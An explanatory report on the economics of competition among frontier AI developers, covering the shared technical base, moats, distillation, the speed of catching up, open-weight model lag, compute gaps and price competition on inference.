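# Competition among AI developers on a shared technical base: effects on talent, capital and the pace of deployment

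## What AI developers share and what a moat is

A small group of companies trains the most capable AI models. They compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and they build on much the same research, chips and data centres. Because several of them can get most of what goes into a model, a company that pulls ahead usually has rivals close behind within months. Engineers, investors and economists have argued since 2023 about whether anyone can earn a lasting profit from a better model, and whether the pressure to stay ahead brings good products to people sooner or crowds out slower work.

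Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out the capacity, known as compute. Developers use compute to train models and then to run them in response to requests, which is called inference. They usually sell inference by the token, a fragment of text. Some customers call a model directly from their own software, through an interface known as an API. Others pay for a finished product built around the model, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the programming tool Claude Code. The mix of API and product revenue differs between companies. *Up the Stack*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapur on where profits in AI will end up, notes that ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, while Anthropic in early 2026 still earned most of its money through its API.

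### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability available. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train models. In China, many more companies have this ability. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that reached the top three by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, that same month.

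Any such list depends on the month and the measure used. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored 51 or above. By mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six developers had one: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), xAI, listed as SpaceXAI (54), and Z.ai and Meta (51 each). Google, which Gul places among the top three in November, was not among them. Since then, Google has released its Gemini 4 models and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2.

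### The shared technical base

Methods are the most widely shared layer. Developers have improved models mainly by training larger ones, letting them compute for longer before answering, and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading developers adopted all three at almost the same time. Anyone can read a published method or download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, but not everyone can use either at full scale.

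Chips are the part of the shared base where money begins to matter. Nvidia and AMD sell processors to many buyers, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. Manufacturing offers even less choice, because the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Large buyers take much of the supply. Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The base also differs somewhat between developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

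A few cloud companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents by peak speed, so it is a rough guide to useful capacity. Epoch AI found that Google held the most, mainly in chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and from Google, its direct rival. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That leaves capacity for a newcomer with enough money to rent it.

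Developers also buy data, such as questions, model answers and grading rules written by specialists. They disclose little about their suppliers, so this part of the shared base is hard to measure. One public example of a supplier's work is GDP.pdf, a test made by the data company Surge AI. A model answers questions from 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, and graders check its answers against 1,275 criteria written by experts. Artificial Analysis publishes the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side. Such work costs money to commission, but some training data is free, including datasets of conversations published by volunteers.

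Benchmarks give rivals a common target. A fifth of the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis weighted it in June 2026, came from a test of professional tasks, 16% from work in a computer terminal and 14% from simulated banking service. Anyone can see where a competitor is ahead and by how much. Competing on the same benchmarks does not necessarily make all models alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses developers who divide their investment among several skills. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted across the skills, minus what it spends. If all developers turn investment into skill in much the same way, they end up with similar models.

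Suppose there are two developers and two skills, and each developer is four times as productive in a different skill. At a moderate cost of investment, there is a stable outcome in which each invests only in its own speciality. If investment is very cheap, each developer pushes its speciality so far that further gains there become small, and it then invests in the other skill too. The payoff in this model is a win rate rather than profit. Still, the data that Raman and colleagues took from OpenRouter and from LM Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, suggest a similar pattern. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but they kept their particular strengths.

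The last layer is people. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, describes rivals that hire from the same small pool of researchers while relying on the same cloud providers and investing in one another. In 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. High pay helps a developer hire researchers but is not always enough, because they also consider how much compute they will get and how much say they will have over what to build.

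Methods, open-weight models and public tests are available to every developer, while chips, cloud capacity, commissioned data and experienced researchers go to those who can pay. A developer can therefore easily learn what a rival has done, but needs a lot of money to do it at the same scale.

### What a moat is

A *moat* is anything that lets a company keep its profits when rivals try to copy or undercut it. Google's office software gives it a moat because Google can include its Gemini assistant in a subscription that companies already pay for, so a rival's assistant sold separately has to compete with something that looks free.

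A *lead* is the period in which a developer offers something its rivals cannot yet match. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index on 9 June 2026, OpenAI was one point behind by mid-July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable's successor, according to Artificial Analysis. A *moat* protects a developer's profits after its lead runs out.

*Switching cost* is what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier, and high switching costs are one of the most common sources of a moat. A company whose assistant has built up months of stored documents, memory and customized workflows would have to rebuild them if it switched. A programmer who sends requests through a routing tool that works with every provider loses almost nothing by switching. Narayanan and Kapur think that low switching costs and similar models will push the price of plain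 inference towards the cost of supplying it, and that developers will therefore look for moats in products.

A *spillover* is a benefit of one company's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. In March 2023, a group of university researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna for about $300 using ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so they benefited from some of OpenAI's work without paying OpenAI for it. *Appropriability* is the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep. If a model saves a law firm $1,000 of work and the firm pays $20 for the tokens, the developer keeps 2% of the value.

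*Business stealing* is profit that a company gains by taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the total. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Any gain from customers who switched to an equivalent service was business stealing, but the total also grew if customers were new to AI or got a better service. A customer count can't be used to tell these cases apart.

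### The Google memo of 2023

The investor Warren Buffett made "moat" a business term. Its use in AI began with a document that circulated inside Google in April 2023. Fortune (2023) named Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at the company, as the author. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in their newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

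Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while a third competitor overtook both. Meta announced a model called LLaMA in February 2023, and its parameters leaked within a week. Over the following weeks, students and hobbyists made it follow instructions, handle images and run on a laptop. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this affordable. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary retraining may change every one. LoRA freezes the table and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying a table of 4,096 by 8 with another of 8 by 4,096. These two smaller tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, so LoRA trains 1/256 as many. An update for a popular size of model cost about $100, and people could stack one person's update on another's.

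Sernau made several predictions based on this. Small models that many people improved quickly would outperform giant ones that a company retrained from scratch. Customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Companies would be unable to keep secrets because researchers regularly left for competitors. Meta would gain most because outsiders were improving its design for free. Open models would eventually overtake OpenAI unless it changed its approach.

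The evidence for near-parity was thin even then. Vicuna's quality rating came from another AI model, a method Sernau himself called suspect. The evidence for Koala, a second chatbot, was that people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, which counts every tie in Koala's favour.

Three and a half years later, the forecast about secrets seems to have held up best. Researchers move between developers, methods spread, and leads are short. Training on a rival's outputs, as the Vicuna team did, is now openly disputed. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Critics reply that the practice is standard in AI development. The gap between open-weight and closed models has also stayed narrow. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek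 R1* (2026), open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost, and some American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

The forecast about customers has been wrong so far. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures discussed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale. The "about as good" condition has proved hard to meet, and many buyers will pay for the remaining difference. Giant models did not become a handicap either, since large and expensive training runs have kept producing better models. Meta was not the winner. The strongest open-weight competition has come from Chinese companies, many with a large business or a wealthy parent behind them, and little has come from people with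 laptops. Sernau was right that technical knowledge makes a poor moat, but he underestimated how much else a frontier model requires.

### Two claims about competition

Some people think competition on a shared base brings useful products to the public sooner. Others think it weakens the reasons to do slow work, such as research with a distant payoff or careful testing before release. Both could be true if companies speed up the next product by taking people and compute away from the one after it.

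*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers competing for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first, where a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them have at stake. They move faster than they would under a common rule, partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others but mostly because of the contest itself. In the baseline case, removing the contest eliminates more than 90% of the extra risk of catastrophe from racing. That figure depends on fitting the model to an assumption that racing developers put half their compute into research. Speed in the model means the speed of research, which may not produce anything useful to customers.

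*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and energy investment, has a model in which competition can instead lower the return on improving capability. Two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices, and each further improvement can add less to revenue than it would for a monopolist. The disagreement is about what a developer is paid for. Rivals spend more and hurry when the reward is a prize for arriving first, but they have less reason to invest when it is a stream of sales that competitors can undercut, least of all in work that will take years and that others can copy when it is done.

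Developers with short leads have reason to bring release dates forward, because a one-month delay uses up a sixth of a six-month lead but only a twenty-fourth of a two-year one. They also need the next advance almost at once, which raises what they will pay for the few researchers who might deliver it. They need outside capital too, because they have to secure compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. Raising that capital then helps them compete. *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported, when Anthropic filed for its share sale in June 2026, that whichever company reached the public market first stood to gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

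Falling behind, even briefly, appears to cost a developer revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's, which Mowshowitz considers slow growth for the company and attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Seasonal effects and customers' complaints about how Anthropic retained their data may also have contributed.

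## How an advance spreads from one developer to the others

When one developer improves its models, its rivals may get the method, a large sample of the new model's answers, or the model itself, or they may learn only that the improvement is possible. They can read a paper on the day it appears but may need months of computing to use it.

### Papers and open-weight releases

A paper gives every developer the same method at the same time, but each still has to test whether it works in its own models, and those experiments are expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that could copy much of what the leaders have worked out, spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. A rival that knew immediately what to do would still need a new training run, which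 might take three months.

A method may also be worth less to a developer with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months. That is a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing newer components from a small modern language model, first one at a time and then together. The components they tested accounted for a gain of less than ten times.

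Most of the remaining efficiency gain came from switching to the transformer, an advantage that grows with scale. Around 2017, developers began using it to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one token after another. The transformer instead compares the tokens in a passage with each other directly. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and all other changes together contributed about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain.

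This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. But if it is even roughly right, a developer with more compute can benefit much more from the same published method than a developer with less.

An open-weight release passes on more than a paper does, because anyone can run the model, study it and train it further. DeepSeek released its models along with a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning, which leaders such as OpenAI and Google can also use. Developers can stop releasing their models, however, just as they can publish less research. Meta argued publicly for open models in July 2024 but had backed away by early 2026, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

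### Distillation

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another model so that it acquires similar abilities. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than reinforcement learning, in which a model has to make many failed attempts before it finds a solution worth rewarding. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes distillation as a way to close the last and most expensive part of the gap between a strong model and one near the frontier. A developer still needs a strong model to start with.

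Distillation takes little data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller one, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller distilled models score lower, and they lose more in science than in mathematics, so mathematics scores alone overstate how much a developer has copied. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and answers 97.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores 92.8% on MATH and 49.1% on GPQA, and one with 1.5 billion scores 83.9% and 33.8%.

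Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but says the evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several techniques behind that result, so it must account for only part of the saving. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and a model probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

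Anthropic accuses Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) recounts how the US government and American developers moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. That seems likely, because a developer that sells answers to millions of customers cannot easily tell how each one uses them. It could keep its best model to itself or sell it only to customers it trusts, but it would give up revenue.

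### Learning that something is possible

A competitor's product can give a developer evidence that a research project will work, even if the developer never sees the method or collects any outputs. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded, but managers give it a 10% chance. The expected return is $10 million, so they turn it down. Then a competitor releases a product that does the same thing. The managers raise their estimate to 60%, which brings the expected return to $60 million, and they approve the project.

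Epoch AI compares the way developers match each other's advances to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first ran one in 1954. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, the first reasoning model, but several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

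Those are fast imitations, but seven months is still a fair amount of time for a developer to have a product to itself. A competitor that knows something can be done has a better idea of where to look, but it still has to pay for the search, including the failed attempts.

### Suppliers and staff

Suppliers spread improvements by selling them to everyone. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put the performance of Nvidia's B200 chip at about 2.5 times that of the older H100. Any developer that can buy or rent B200s gets that improvement without doing any chip research. A developer can get chips sooner or negotiate a better price, but it can keep a hardware advance from its rivals only if it designs its own chips. Suppliers of training data may also carry ideas from one client to another.

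Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move from universities to the richest developers, so Epoch AI doubts that these moves help laggards much more than leaders.

### How much of a model's performance is shared

If technique spreads through all these channels, inventing it should give a developer much less advantage than having more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), from the same MIT group as Gundlach, tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They divided the differences between scores into parts associated with training compute, the release period (progress shared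 by all developers) and the company, plus a remainder specific to each model.

To compare these parts, they converted each into an equivalent amount of compute. Using ten times as much compute raised a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, by 0.79. Being released in the last of three periods rather than the first raised them by 0.69. The shared progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79, or about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 could match an early 2023 model with less than a seventh of the compute, even if it had invented nothing itself.

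The differences between companies were larger. The group of small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results, and 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Compute efficiency also varied widely among a single company's models, with a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. That would be odd if each company applied one secret recipe to all its models. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialization and the general uncertainty of training may explain the variation.

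These figures are weaker evidence of secret techniques at the frontier than they appear. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish either company statistically from the small developers. Mertens and colleagues also count the use of "teacher models" as a company technique, so some of what looks proprietary could have been distilled from another company's model.

At the frontier, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% in the last period. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. The total gain was about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency compared with other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3.

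The result is quite different for modest abilities. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and companies' own techniques contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. This helps explain why a company with little money can soon match an old frontier model but still be unable to take the lead.

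Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for many closed models, but the main result did not change when they left those models out. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached a similar conclusion for earlier years, attributing 60% to 95% of the gains to compute.

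Gundlach's results make it harder to separate the effects of compute and technique. If some techniques help mainly at large scale, part of the gain that a regression attributes to compute comes from shared techniques that only large spenders can exploit.

### How quickly developers catch up

Raman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how fast gaps close. In their contest model, where developers divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics, developer i's payoff is:

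$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{k} w_k\,\sigma\big(F_i(x_i)_k - F_j(x_j)_k\big) - c\Big(\sum_k x_{i,k}\Big)$$

Here N is the number of developers and xᵢ is the list of developer i's investments. The function Fᵢ turns those investments into levels of skill, and wₖ is the weight that evaluators give to skill k. The function σ turns a difference in skill into a probability of winning, which is one half when two models are equal. The last term, c, is the total cost of the developer's investments. With two developers, one skill and a logistic curve for σ, a developer one unit behind wins 27% of comparisons. Catching up would raise that to 50%, so the developer will catch up if doing so costs less than 0.23 on the same scale.

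The model can also cover many periods, with each developer adding to its earlier investments. Gaps between developers then shrink towards zero if further investment yields less and less for everyone and if developers direct enough of their improvement to the skills where they are behind. The model involves no copying, since each developer's skill depends only on its own investments. A laggard can catch up because it still has easier improvements to make, so catching up does not by itself show that knowledge has leaked.

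Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They concentrated on eight categories with a continuous record, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They also used daily OpenRouter traffic for 408 models from January 2025 to September 2026. They could match 213 of these to LM Arena models, and those 213 carried 71.3% of the tokens.

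In their central test, Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions on which a developer's top-rated model changed, across 12 developers. For each category, they compared the size of the improvement with the developer's distance from its best rival just before the release. If a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 points more there on average, after adjustment for the developer's usual results in that category and for general progress that quarter.

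Suppose each release by the trailing developer closes 48% of the gap with the leader. A gap of 100 points on the usual rating scale becomes 52 after one release, 27 after two and 14 after three. The weaker model would win 36% of comparisons at first, then 43%, 46% and 48%. After three releases, most people could hardly tell the two models apart. This example illustrates the coefficient and is not a forecast. The leader also releases new models, and with statistical uncertainty alone, the share of the gap closed per release could be anywhere between about 25% and 71%.

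Chance could explain part of this result. A model with an unluckily low rating looks further behind than it is, so its successor seems to improve a lot merely by getting a fair one. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the coefficient fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. A separate check on 116,257 individual comparisons suggested that chance alone might produce a coefficient of about 0.10. The tendency to catch up looks solid, but its size is much less certain, because the estimate was 0.46 for 2025 releases, 0.85 for 2026 releases, and 0.95 in a comparison of categories within the same release.

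The whole field has also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times, which suggests that the narrowing did not come only from a few companies releasing many similar models.

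Customers also spread their usage more widely. Raman and colleagues measured this with an effective number of suppliers, which accounts for each one's size. Four developers with a quarter of the traffic each count as four, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 1.9. From January 2025 to August 2026, this number grew 2.4 times for models and 2.7 times for developers. Quality still mattered, since models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of all tokens.

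Despite this crowding, developers kept distinct strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that two developers' profiles were on average about as similar as randomly shuffled ones. Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better at following instructions and handling long queries. These differences grew at first and later shrank.

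The coefficient of 0.48 accounts for each developer's usual position, so catching up is compatible with keeping distinct strengths. For example, a company that is usually weak in creative writing can recover from a bad release without ever matching the leader in that area.

Raman and colleagues do not claim that rankings or competition caused any of this. Competition and model development change together, and the data can't be used to separate their effects. They also caution that a difference between profiles may not matter to users, and that OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic and assigns some of it to models automatically. Two models can also look alike on LM Arena if voters seldom ask questions hard enough to reveal the differences between them.

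### The lag of open-weight models

When an open-weight model matches an older closed model, anyone can use those abilities, so the lag between the two is another measure of how fast abilities spread. Epoch AI measured this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher outright rather than just come within the margin of error.

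That margin can change how Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 compares with earlier models. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been level with Gemini 3 Pro or even well ahead of it.

The lag was a little shorter before, when Epoch AI found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. More recent and narrower measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its results, puts it at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI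 models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for a test whose questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

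Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By that standard, open models were much closer to closed ones in the summer of 2026 than when the measured gap was smallest. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code and automatic checks make improvement easier. In other areas it expects them to always be catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

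### Unequal compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut the compute a developer needed to a quarter, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need 2.5 times what it had. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a gap of this size, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that would.

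The difference is easiest to see between the United States and China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated each building's capacity from the number and type of its cooling units and combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equal in performance to some 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

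A comparison of two sites cannot show how much compute each country has, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Memory chips are one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

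Chinese developers have made up for some of this by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the capacity available to China this way at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Before the US government intervened, the forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

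The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain buyers headquartered in the US. BIS (2026) says it wants to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip shipments.

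Parekh says this rule, action against chip smuggling and the restrictions on distillation attack three sources of Chinese progress at once, and expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. This is one commentator's judgement, and because training a model takes months, no model released by early December could show the rule's effect.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

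Every measure of catching up described here compares models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include one example, an AI "co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 without releasing it. The system has no score on the index, so it cannot affect the measured lag.

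Keeping a model private also closes several of the channels. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they do not learn that it exists unless the developer discloses it. The developer can still use the model in its own research. If it does so for three months before the model goes on sale, an open-weight competitor that matches the model four months after that is seven months behind the developer.

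## Price competition and the search for lasting advantages

A developer that starts selling its best model can expect close competitors within months. Economists generally expect such competition to push the price down toward marginal cost, and much of the debate over whether AI developers can hold lasting advantages is about how well that account fits AI.

### Bertrand competition

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published this account in 1883. Suppose companies A and B sell the same model service, and supplying a million tokens costs each of them $2 in chips and electricity. Customers want 1,000 million tokens a day and always buy from the cheaper seller. If both companies charge $10 per million and split the market equally, each makes a profit of 500 × $8, or $4,000, a day.

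A then cuts its price to $9.90, takes every customer and makes 1,000 × $7.90, or $7,900. B now sells nothing, so it cuts its price to $9.80 and makes $7,800. The two keep undercutting each other until both charge $2. At that point neither can do better, because a higher price would drive away all its customers and a lower one would lose money on every sale.

The $2 is the *marginal cost*, the cost of supplying one more unit. It excludes the cost of training, which both companies paid before they sold anything, so neither recovers any of it. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to wipe out the profit a monopolist would have made.

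The result changes if one company has lower costs. If A can supply a million tokens for $1.50, it can charge $1.99, keep the whole market and make $0.49 on each million. B could match that price only at a loss.

### How well the theory fits inference

Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. One condition is that sellers offer much the same product. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of benchmarks. Apple keeps its margins high partly by advertising qualities that buyers cannot measure, whereas AI developers often advertise qualities that buyers can measure. In *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Meta promises more "intelligence per dollar" than two named competitors.

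Still, the models differ, and some customers pay more for a better one. OpenAI charges four times as much per token for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 5 points lower on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Models are closer to interchangeable for routine work, where several are good enough, than for the hardest tasks.

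The sellers must also have similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur expect this because methods spread quickly and the leading developers spend similar amounts on training. Costs may be similar over a year or two, but they can differ widely at any one moment. Meta's small model Muse Ember has the same input and output token prices as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that both score 36 on the index, but that Ember costs $0.14 per task and Haiku $0.41, presumably because Ember uses fewer tokens. Meta can therefore undercut Anthropic without changing its token prices, at least until Anthropic releases a more efficient model.

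AI developers are clearly free to change their prices, as price competition requires. In September 2026 OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half its predecessor's rate. It replaced that model seven days later with one that gave a larger discount on repeated input, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Railways and utilities sometimes colluded to keep prices up. Narayanan and Kapur think AI developers are very unlikely to manage this, because so many companies sell models just below the frontier.

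Switching between AI developers is easy for software that calls a model through an API, but harder for a company that has built its work around a finished product. Bertrand's account of price competition fits AI least well on capacity, because in his account the cheaper seller can serve every customer, whereas AI developers are short of compute.

### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times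 less.

The rate depends heavily on what a researcher measures. Roodman and Bye found annual declines by a factor of 7 to 10 on game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from a factor of 3 a year on one mathematics test to 1,000 a year for token prices at some levels of performance. Benchmark costs also leave out part of what a business pays to get work done, such as repeated attempts and an employee's time checking the result.

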